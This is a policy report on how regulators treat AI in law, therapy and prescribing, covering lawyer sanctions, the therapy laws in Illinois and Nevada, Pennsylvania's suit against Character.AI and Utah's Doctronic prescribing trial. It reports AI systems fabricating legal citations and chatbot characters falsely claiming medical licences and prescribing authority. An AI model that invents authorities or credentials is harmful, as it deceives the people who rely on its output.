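California gives driverless software something close to a driving licence, but states license only people to practise law or give therapy. A licensing body can therefore discipline a professional who misuses AI, and a state can try to stop a company from selling work that the law reserves for licence holders. There is a long public record of lawyers being punished over their use of AI. Therapy chatbots are a current test of the rules on unlicensed practice.

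### What lawyers owe when they use AI

The American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national association, set out lawyers' duties in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. The opinion binds nobody directly. It interprets the ABA's model rules of conduct, which nearly every state has adopted in some version and enforces through its courts and disciplinary bodies. The ABA applied six existing duties to generative AI:

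- Competence. Lawyers must understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output as closely as the tool and the task require.
- Confidentiality. They need a client's informed consent before entering the client's information into a tool that learns from what users type. A standard clause in the engagement letter is not enough.
- Communication. They must tell clients about AI use if asked, and also when its output will influence a significant decision in the case.
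- Candour. They must check that the authorities they cite to a court are real, and correct any false statement.
- Supervision. Managers must set clear policies and train their staff.
- Fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes instructing a tool to draft a document may charge for those 15 minutes and the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours saved.

These duties predate generative AI, so disciplinary bodies could enforce them without waiting for a legislature to act. The duties let lawyers judge how much checking to do, but no reasonable reading of them allows a lawyer to cite a case that does not exist.

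### Invented citations since Mata v. Avianca

In 2023 two New York lawyers representing a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. When the judge asked for copies of the decisions, the lawyers submitted text that ChatGPT had also written. The judge found that they had acted in bad faith and imposed a $5,000 penalty. The case, Mata v. Avianca, made news around the world, and the programmer Simon Willison hoped the publicity would make other lawyers more careful. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that hope naive.

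Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, began collecting such cases in April 2025. His database lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, meaning false content that an AI model presents as fact. It also includes a few cases in which AI use was only alleged. The database had 116 cases in May 2025 and 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

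Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 American entries in October and found that 885 involved people representing themselves, who have no licence to lose, and 587 involved lawyers. The pattern is similar in Britain, where Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, attributed 64 percent of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents to people without a lawyer and 18 percent to lawyers or their firms.

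### Court sanctions and bar discipline

Most of the penalties lawyers have received came from judges protecting their own courts, not from the bodies that control licences.

| | Court sanction | Professional discipline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The judge hearing the case | A disciplinary judge, tribunal or state supreme court |
| What usually starts it | The judge or the opposing lawyer cannot find a cited case | A complaint, or a referral from a judge |
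| Possible penalties | Fines, the other side's costs, removal from the case, a ban from that court | Reprimand, suspension or loss of the licence |
| Example | Mata v. Avianca, 2023: $5,000 | People v. Crabill, Colorado, 2023: suspension for a year and a day, with 90 days served and the rest stayed during probation |

The Colorado lawyer, Crabill, discovered the false citations before a hearing but did not alert the court, and he blamed an intern. Courts also treat concealment severely. In February 2026 a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming. In June another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. The suspension did not itself take away their licences to practise elsewhere, though it resembles professional discipline.

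Court penalties vary widely. Vaquill found a dollar figure in 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers. The median was $3,000 and the maximum was $110,204. A judge can also remove a lawyer from a case. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* describes a federal judge in Massachusetts who barred a California lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs.

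The database flags a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 entries, or 20 percent. Licensing bodies have probably punished fewer lawyers than that, since the database may count a judge's referral to the bar as a sanction. In Lee's British collection, only one entry in 100 came from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal. In an Ontario disciplinary case, a lawyer who used invented citations had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, according to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026). Disciplinary cases often take months or years, and much of the process is confidential, so some may still be pending.

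### Whether sanctions have slowed the errors

The threat of sanctions did not stop the number of cases from growing in the first three years. Vaquill counted four American entries involving lawyers in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to 10 October. The use of AI also grew greatly, and nobody knows how many filings written with AI contained no mistakes, so the error rate could have fallen while the number of cases rose.

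The quarterly count has begun to fall. Robert reports 462 cases worldwide in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions. The database grew by 150 cases between 10 October and 23 November, so at least 33 of them date from before the fourth quarter. Even so, reversing the 19 percent fall between the first and third quarters would take many late additions.

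Charlotin mainly credits better AI tools for the decline. If fear of discipline were driving it, cases involving lawyers should fall faster than those involving people who represent themselves, but the quarterly totals combine the two groups, so they can't test this. On the current evidence, Charlotin's explanation seems more likely.

Lawyers still need to check the output of AI products made for legal research. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that these products gave hallucinated answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Newer versions may well do better, but in April 2026 a federal appeals court dealt with a lawyer who had used one of them, Westlaw's CoCounsel. Errors may also be getting harder to spot. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) lists misrepresented precedents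 and false quotations among the common types, after outright fabrications. Someone has to read the case to catch these errors, because looking it up only confirms that it exists.

Courts still have an easier job than most regulators of AI, and they have advantages that a rejected job applicant in New York lacks. The judge has the brief, the opposing lawyer is paid to find its weaknesses, and anyone with access to a legal library can check a citation in minutes.

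### An English law firm built on AI

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorises law firms as well as individual solicitors in England and Wales. On 6 May 2025 it announced it had authorised Garfield, a firm that provides its services through AI. Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* reports that a commercial litigator and a quantum physicist founded Garfield to help businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. The firm charges £2 for a letter, according to New Law Journal's *AI law firm gets regulatory approval* (2025). Few solicitors could profitably chase a £300 invoice, so many of Garfield's customers would otherwise have no lawyer.

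The SRA examined how the firm would check its work, protect confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. Garfield's software cannot suggest case law, a use of AI that has caused lawyers much trouble, and it needs the client's approval before each step. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the firm does, according to Scottish Legal News' *First AI-driven law firm approved by regulator*. If the software sends a misleading claim, the SRA can discipline the accountable solicitor and withdraw the firm's authorisation.

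Most American states could not easily copy the SRA's approval of Garfield. They license individual lawyers, and most forbid non-lawyers to own part of a law firm, although Arizona dropped that ban in 2021. In most states, a software company therefore has to stay outside the profession and argue that it does not practise law. The SRA's chief executive expected Garfield to be the "first of many AI-driven law firms", according to the Law Gazette. Garfield's approval is better evidence that a regulator can set conditions in advance than that AI can handle legal work generally, because the SRA started with small debts and a narrow set of documents.

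### Illinois and Nevada restrict AI therapy

Two American states, Illinois and Nevada, took the opposite approach with therapy in 2025. They reserved therapy for licensed people and restricted how those people could use AI, without creating a way for an AI service to qualify for approval. The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* and the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025).

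| | Illinois | Nevada |
|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025 | July 2025 |
| Companies may not | Offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it | Offer AI "specifically programmed" to do the work of a mental health professional, or suggest that their AI can provide such care |
| Licensed therapists may use AI for | Administration, record-keeping and some analysis, and for draft treatment plans that they review | Administrative tasks, including organising session notes |
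| Enforcer | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation | Division of Public and Behavioral Health; therapists also answer to their own boards |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 per violation, which the department imposes after a hearing | $15,000 per violation, which the division must sue to recover |

The Illinois act prohibits therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect their emotions. It also requires them to get a client's written consent before using AI with a recorded or transcribed session. The Nevada law also prohibits public schools from using AI to do the mental health work of a counsellor or psychologist.

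Illinois relies on complaints to find violations, according to Particle.news' *Illinois Launches Complaint-Based Enforcement of AI Therapy Ban*. Neither state appears to have announced a penalty by early December 2026. The Illinois act still had some effect, because the AI therapy service Ash blocked users in the state while waiting for clarity about the rules. That outcome is hard to judge, since some users may have found a human therapist, while others may have turned to a general chatbot or gone without help.

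Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state could deny residents a safe and effective treatment. Some evidence suggests that such a treatment is possible. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth College found that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell more among people who used a chatbot called Therabot than among people on a waiting list. Researchers monitored the conversations and could step in, so the trial is weak evidence about unsupervised apps. But neither law gives a developer with strong trial results a way to get permission, as the FDA's rules do for medical devices.

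### How "wellness" products avoid the rules

Both states exempt self-help products that do not claim to offer professional care. The exemption protects books and meditation recordings, but it also gives chatbot companies a reason to avoid the word "therapy".

Suppose two apps use the same model and respond to a user's panic attack with the same breathing exercise and questions about what triggered it. One company advertises its app as an "AI therapist" and the other as a "wellness companion". Nevada forbids the first company's advertising, but the second company can argue that it sells self-help. As with the FDA's exemption for wellness devices, whether the law applies depends heavily on how the seller describes the product.

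The Illinois act gives officials more grounds to challenge how a company labels its product. It defines therapy to include services that "improve" a person's mental health, which could cover many wellness apps. Officials could also argue that a chatbot is a service, not self-help material, because it answers each user individually. The act does not settle the point, and companies will probably market their products under whichever reading suits them.

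Nevada's ban is even harder to apply to general-purpose chatbots. People discuss depression and grief with ChatGPT, but OpenAI built it to answer questions on almost anything, so the state would struggle to show that it was "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care. The ban therefore mainly affects specialist apps, including those whose developers may have tested them on patients, and may not cover the chatbots with the most users.

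### Pennsylvania sues Character.AI

Pennsylvania used a much older kind of law, medical licensing. On 1 May 2026 the state and its Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, accusing it of practising medicine without a licence. The company runs Character.AI, where users create and talk to fictional characters. The health law firm Hooper Lundy calls the lawsuit the first such case that state regulators have brought against a chatbot developer.

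The suit grew out of a conversation with a character called Emilie. According to NPR (2026), the bot allegedly told a state investigator that it had attended medical school at Imperial College London and was licensed in Britain and Pennsylvania. It supplied a false Pennsylvania licence number. On medication, it allegedly replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor."

The state wants a court order to stop the conduct. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) quotes the statute that lets the board request such an order without proving that anyone was hurt. That makes the case much simpler, since proving that a chatbot's advice made a particular person ill would require medical records and experts.

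Character.AI has told users for years that its characters are not real people, and it can argue that a user who talks to an invented doctor knows it is fiction. The state's best answer is that the character gave a licence number, because a disclaimer at the edge of the screen is less convincing when the character offers what looks like proof of a real qualification. It is less obvious that a company "practises medicine" when one user writes the character and another talks to it.

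Pennsylvania has put more effort into finding such cases than most licensing authorities. The Shapiro Administration set up a 12-member task force and gave the public a form, a hotline and an email address for reporting bots. But a month after the lawsuit, the news outlet Spotlight PA obtained false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers from characters on five other services: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. White (2026) explains in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that the reporter sometimes had to write the description used to create the doctor character. Those cases are less comparable to one involving a ready-made character, but the services still let the characters invent a licence.

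Chatbot companies hold no licence that a board could suspend, so any board would have to seek a court order or a statutory fine against each company separately, and the company is often based in another state. The total from a $10,000 fine depends on how officials count violations, and the Illinois act does not say whether one chatbot that talks to 5,000 residents counts as one violation or 5,000.

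Consumer protection law avoids some of these difficulties. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", of never testing whether its service matched a human lawyer's work. The company agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop making such claims without evidence. The FTC did not have to prove that the software had practised law. Other states have investigated or sued Character.AI under different laws. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) notes that Kentucky had accused it of violating consumer protection law by exposing minors to harm.

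### Free speech and rules about talk

A therapy chatbot produces only words, so its maker can argue that a ban violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. The Supreme Court strengthened that argument on 31 March 2026, when it decided Chiles v. Salazar by eight votes to one.

Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado who used only conversation in her treatment, challenged a state law against conversion therapy for minors, meaning treatment that tries to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Supreme Court held that the law, as applied to talk therapy, discriminated by viewpoint and had to face strict scrutiny. Few laws survive this test, which requires the state to prove that its restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains.

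Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, warning that the decision could undermine states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). The majority presented its decision as more limited. Mauler and Osorio, who welcomed the result, note in *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) that Justice Neil Gorsuch called the question "a narrow one".

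Chiles leaves open whether a state can ban AI therapy. The Colorado law in that case allowed counsellors to express one view about a client's sexuality and punished them for expressing another. Illinois bars unlicensed therapy whatever the chatbot recommends, so a court could treat its act as an ordinary rule about who may practise a profession. A company would reply that the state is still restricting speech because of its subject. Some courts were receptive to similar arguments even before Chiles. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for a retired Texas vet who had emailed advice to pet owners without doing the physical examination that the state required.

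Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that Character.AI's output was speech.

Pennsylvania's case is probably the safest from a First Amendment challenge, because it centres on a false claim to hold a medical licence, and the First Amendment gives little protection to commercial deception. Nevada's ban on suggesting that an AI can provide mental health care is more open to challenge. If a company had good trial evidence that its chatbot treated depression, the state would be punishing it for saying something accurate.

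### Whose interests boards protect

Licensing laws limit both harm and competition. Critics say boards of practitioners use these laws to protect their colleagues' incomes. The best-known example involves tooth whitening.

By 2003 people without dental licences were whitening teeth in North Carolina, often for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the State Board of Dental Examiners, mostly about the low prices and seldom about injuries. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters telling whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, often warning that unlicensed dentistry was a crime. Many stopped, although state law did not mention tooth whitening and no court had ruled that it was dentistry.

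The FTC accused North Carolina's dental board of illegally suppressing competition. The board replied that antitrust law does not apply to a state. In North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC (2015), the Supreme Court rejected that defence by six votes to three. Under the ruling, if people active in a profession control its board, the board is immune from antitrust law only when the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must have no stake in the market, must review the substance of the board's decisions, and must be able to overturn them.

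A medical board that demanded by letter that every chatbot company leave the state would run the same risk. Pennsylvania's board took a safer course by asking a judge to decide. The Illinois ban is even less vulnerable to an antitrust claim, because the legislature passed it and a state department enforces it.

Professions can lobby a legislature too, so the suspicion of self-interest remains. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) reports that Illinois officials said the act was also meant for "protecting the jobs" of mental health providers. A representative of the state's social workers' association thanked the licensing department for advising on the law, in a statement published by IDFPR (2025). Utah's medical board, which has objected to the state's trial of AI prescribing, is open to the same suspicion. Self-interest does not prove the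 objections wrong, since therapists may fear for their incomes and also be right that a chatbot can miss signs of suicide.

Boards reply that only practitioners can judge the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would have done. This argument is persuasive for clinical questions. If a chatbot tells a patient with bipolar disorder that skipping a dose is fine, a psychiatrist can judge how dangerous that is, and a state official with no medical training usually cannot. The argument is less persuasive when a board is deciding whether a cheaper competitor may enter the market, because clinical expertise is not enough to determine how many people go untreated at current prices.

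States can consult practitioners without giving them the final decision. Psychiatrists could review transcripts and testify about the risks, and a judge or an official with no practice to protect could decide what to allow. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) offers a partial model. Solicitors do not hold a majority on its board, and it approved a firm that charges £2 for a letter.

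## Utah's trial of AI prescribing

Utah has created a way to permit AI products that state rules would otherwise block, whereas Illinois gives developers of therapy chatbots no way to qualify for approval. The company Doctronic has used Utah's process to renew patients' prescriptions since January 2026. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials describe the trial as the first American programme in which AI may legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. Physicians approve every renewal in the first phase, but the software is meant to eventually issue most renewals itself.

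### How Utah sets a rule aside

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within the state's Department of Commerce in May 2024 to study AI, protect the public and foster innovation. A company that thinks a state rule blocks its product can ask the office for a regulatory mitigation agreement, a contract that waives named rules for that company for a limited time, under monitoring. TechBuzz News (2024) notes that an agreement can instead reduce the fines for breaking a rule.

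According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can grant an agreement only if the head of the agency that normally enforces the rule also signs it. For health products, this is usually the Division of Professional Licensing, which is in the same department as the office. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, by 12 months each time. The office can end it at any time, for any reason. Federal law still applies during the trial, and patients keep their right to sue. The results are supposed to help the legislature decide whether to change the rule permanently.

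California wrote the conditions for its driverless car permits into rules that apply to every company, whereas Utah negotiates its conditions with each one. Negotiating lets Utah tailor the conditions to the product, but the quality of the safeguards then depends on what officials think to ask for.

### The Doctronic agreement

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the version that the parties signed on 23 and 24 October 2025. In it, the licensing division promises not to treat Doctronic's AI as an unlicensed practitioner when it renews prescriptions. The division also promises not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient. The office tells the public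 that every order has an accountable practitioner. A patient could still sue, but the waiver removes much of the professional accountability that normally comes with being the named prescriber.

The AI may renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. Each renewal lasts 30, 60 or 90 days. A licensed professional must already have prescribed the drug, and the AI cannot change the dose. The list of drugs excludes controlled substances, injections and short courses of antibiotics.

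A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves his or her identity and uploads a photograph of the bottle or an old label.
2. The software compares the prescription with the patient's record in Surescripts, a national network of prescription data.
3. It asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health.
4. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician licensed in Utah.

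The software must refer a case to a physician if it finds conflicting information, a possible complication or too much clinical complexity. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

The agreement provides for less physician review as the trial goes on:

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
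| Three | All later patients | A sample of 5 to 10 percent each month |

The office has since tightened the first threshold. Each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the original rule, automatic renewal of blood thinners could have begun after 250 patients who were taking mostly blood pressure pills. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of only 10 percent of cases, which would be a much weaker safeguard than the one in the agreement.

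Doctronic's agreement with Utah requires it to report how often physicians agree with its AI but sets no minimum rate. Utah's later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, requires a rate of more than 98 percent for the first 250 requests and more than 99 percent for the next 1,000, according to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce.

The main terms of the Doctronic agreement do not mention malpractice insurance. The office now says that every company in the programme must either insure itself against AI-related malpractice claims or set aside its own money for them. Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. But its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and capped damages at $200 or six months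 of fees, whichever was greater. In May 2026, four months after launch, the office proposed removing the first clause and lifting the cap for renewals. A court might have refused to enforce such terms, but they could still have discouraged an injured patient from making a claim.

### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, eleven members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), eight physicians and three physician assistants, asked the state to suspend the trial immediately. They wrote that the board had learned of the trial only once the system was live. They argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because it is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without such a review could stay on outdated treatment for years.

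The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the directors of the AI office and the licensing division noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed. They replied that the trial already met the standard of care because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. They described the board as advisory and suggested that it should have acted in a public meeting. They invited it to review trial data, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists who could help.

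The directors' reason for continuing was sound for phase one but a weaker answer to the board's main concern, renewals without a physician. The directors also did not offer the board a vote on when those renewals would begin. The board's chair, Alan Smith, speaking personally, described the state's message as "no, you don't have a say in it", according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The same story reports that a five-member group of AI specialists, none of them doctors, was overseeing the trial.

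The state had signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the launch, so it had time to consult the board. The board's members may have had an interest in protecting doctors' incomes, but they also had relevant knowledge, some of which the state soon used.

### Missing records and riskier drugs

In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed several changes on 6 May, partly in response to public comments by members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards. It recommended removing flecainide, which controls an irregular heartbeat, from the drug list. Clinicians had reviewed the list before launch and persuaded the state to remove several other drugs, but flecainide had stayed on it.

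For three drugs that prevent blood clots, the office wanted the AI to ask about bleeding, other medicines and planned surgery before each renewal. Any case with a worrying answer would go to a physician. The first renewal would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days. The office proposed similar visits for patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid.

Another question in the memorandum is whether Doctronic should have to obtain each patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received but not kidney tests, new diagnoses or doctors' notes. If a patient falls and a hospital doctor tells them to stop taking a blood pressure pill, the prescription may still look active in Surescripts, and the AI would have no information about the change unless the patient mentioned it.

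The office rejected a strict requirement because it would exclude many people who might benefit most. It cited an estimate that 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that ordinary renewals often involve little checking and so differ from the board's description of how a renewal should work, though it acknowledged that precise national figures were lacking. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense some emergency refills without contacting the prescriber.

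Instead, the office recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or book a free video visit, and that it note why any patients decline both. The office argued that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which records mattered most. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the memorandum. Doctronic's list included metformin, a diabetes drug, and statins, which lower cholesterol, and the office cited both as drugs for which laboratory results are useful. The list also included drugs that prevent clots, and the office wanted laboratory results on file before the AI renewed those.

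The office has confirmed that it removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative that can cause dependence and is used in some headache pills. The state had promised from the start that the AI would not handle addictive substances.

### The first five months

In May 2026, the state published results from the trial's first five months. The percentages below come from Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Neither gives the total number of requests, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The last column converts the percentages to counts per 1,000 requests.

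| Result | Reported share | Per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% of those | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% of those | 698 |
| AI passed the case to a physician | 28% of requests | 280 |
| Physician thought this was right | 69% of those | 193 |
| Physician thought this was too cautious | 31% of those | 87 |

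Physicians who did not approve a renewal at first review wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the information already gathered was enough. About 22 renewals per 1,000 requests had neither physician's support. Without a physician's check, those renewals would have gone to the pharmacy. Some would probably have been harmless, since a physician may want another blood test even when the drug is appropriate.

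Doctronic would have missed Legion's 98 percent threshold even after the second review. The comparison is rough because the companies renew different drugs, but it shows why the state needs to set a threshold before it sees the results.

After about three months, Doctronic had used a published scale of medical risk to rate the cases in which its AI and the physicians disagreed. None ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to defeat the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the system's safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

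The office had no robust evidence of benefits at that point. Supporters cite an estimate that 125,000 Americans a year die because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30 percent of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription, including being unable to afford the drug. Faster renewals could help some of these people but would not make drugs cheaper. To measure the benefit, the state would have to compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way.

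### Why agreement is weak evidence

The physicians who judged the AI's recommendations work with Doctronic, which needs good results to keep its permission and expand. They may well have been honest, but automation bias could still have made them too ready to agree with the AI. They also relied mainly on information the AI had gathered. If it failed to learn about a new kidney problem, the physician might see a summary that seemed complete and agree with the recommendation.

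The rise from 91 to 97 percent is also less impressive than it looks. According to Fierce Healthcare, the second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had wanted more information, so a second opinion could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If second physicians had also reviewed the 655 renewals that the first ones approved, and had questioned 5 percent of them, both physicians would have supported only 622 of the 720 renewals, or 86 percent.

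The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives the office a better comparison. It reports that physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, which suggests that the AI is no more erratic than a doctor. But two physicians who read the same incomplete summary can make the same mistake, and agreement does not measure what happened to the patients.

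A small trial will usually miss rare harms. If each renewal has a probability p of causing serious harm, the chance of seeing no such harm in n renewals is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so when a trial records no serious harm, statisticians treat 3/n as the upper limit on the risk, with 95 percent confidence.

| Renewals with no serious harm | Highest plausible risk |
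|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2%, or 1 in 83 |
| 1,250 | 0.24%, or about 1 in 417 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

If one in 1,000 prescriptions caused a serious injury, there would still be about a 78 percent chance that a drug group's first 250 prescriptions caused none. At 100,000 renewals a year, the same risk would mean about 100 serious injuries.

Even these limits assume that someone notices every injury and connects it to the renewal. A patient who bleeds three weeks after a renewal may go to a hospital where the staff have never heard of Doctronic, and the company has to report only the harms it becomes aware of. Physicians also screen every renewal in phase one, so a clean record in that phase is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone.

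The office has started an independent evaluation to check Doctronic's figures, but the findings do not appear to be public yet. Outside physicians could reread the conversations, obtain fuller records and judge decisions without knowing whether a person or the AI made them. This would reduce bias and fill gaps in the information, but ruling out rare harms would require more cases and a search of hospital or insurance records for later injuries.

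### Doctors' groups and the FDA

Medical organisations have generally objected to the lack of a physician's judgement rather than to AI itself. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, and its Utah chapter wrote to the state's medical board, urging it to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, has called the trial dangerous and said the FDA should not ignore it.

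Academic critics have focused more on how to make such trials safe. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford, considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that a limited use of AI can quickly grow much larger. TechTarget reports that she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania wants AI to meet common standards before it practises medicine, much as doctors must.

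The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. That view is open to challenge because the exemption for decision support software covers advice to professionals, not to patients. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. Utah cannot waive federal device law, so the trial depends partly on the FDA continuing not to intervene.

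### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah now takes more medical advice before it approves a trial. The medical board has formed a working group that meets the office regularly. The office has also recruited 21 advisers, listed in the Utah Department of Commerce's *Clinical AI Advisory Network*. They include hospital doctors, a state legislator, an investor, and Mello, who has criticized the trial. The advisers review proposals and suggest safeguards, but the office still makes every decision. The office told the board it needed help with about 40 new proposals, which is a lot of work for volunteers with other jobs.

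Doctronic's first 12 months ended in October 2026. In July, the company expected to move to automatic renewals soon, but by early December the state had apparently not announced an extension or a move to phase two.

The programme has grown. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists trials by Doctronic, Legion Health, August AI and Nolla Health, and reports that two health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. Nolla's trial, which began on 5 October, goes further than the renewal trials because its AI can diagnose mild acne and issue a patient's first prescription for it. The AI may prescribe only from an approved list of treatments applied to the skin.

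Becker's Hospital Review reports that a physician approves every prescription for Nolla's first 100 patients and reviews the AI's decisions afterwards for the next 400. Physicians then check a weekly sample. Even if none of the first 100 patients is seriously harmed, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as 3 percent. A renewal starts from an earlier clinician's decision, while Nolla's AI also has to make the diagnosis. But a patient can stop using an acne cream that irritates the skin, whereas a mistaken renewal of a blood thinner can kill. Judged by the harm a mistake could do, Nolla's trial may be safer than parts of Doctronic's, even though it gives the AI more authority.

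### One office as sponsor and judge

Utah's trial has produced more public evidence about AI prescribing than a ban or a quiet exemption would have. Anyone can read the contract, the drug list and the board's objections. By contrast, hospitals used Epic's sepsis model for years with far less public information about how it worked. The trial also revealed bad liability terms and a risky drug while physicians were still checking each renewal, which is a strong argument for starting small.

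The FDA and California's DMV also monitor what they approve, but Utah's arrangement is harder to defend because the office also has to foster innovation, negotiates each company's rules, and reports to the legislature on whether its own programme is working. It therefore has reason to respond to a disappointing result by adjusting the programme rather than stopping it.

The licensing division can refuse to sign an agreement, but this is a limited check because its director and the AI office's director both work under the head of the Department of Commerce. The state also bears little of the financial risk because, under the statute reproduced in FindLaw's *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, it is not responsible for claims that arise from a company's participation.

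The office has begun to address this. The state announced in October that outside evaluators approved by the office will now vet new proposals, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements*. But evaluators who depend on the office for work may hesitate to criticise it. They would be more independent if the legislature chose them and they could publish their findings without the office's approval.

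Utah could also keep its system fast while giving the medical board a limited veto. The office could approve and supervise phase one as it does now, since a physician checks each case. Before a drug group moved to automatic renewal, the board could require an independent review against a pass mark set in advance. The board should have to give clinical reasons for any delay, and someone outside the profession should be able to overrule it. These limits would keep doctors from using the veto to protect their income.

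## State attorneys general and general AI laws

Utah's AI office supervises only the companies that ask it for a waiver. State attorneys general have a much wider reach, though they rely mostly on consumer protection laws that are decades older than generative AI. Texas and Colorado have also passed general AI laws, which cover many industries, and left enforcement to their attorneys general. The Texas law is in force, but Colorado postponed its law, then repealed and replaced it before any company had to comply.

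### How an investigation works

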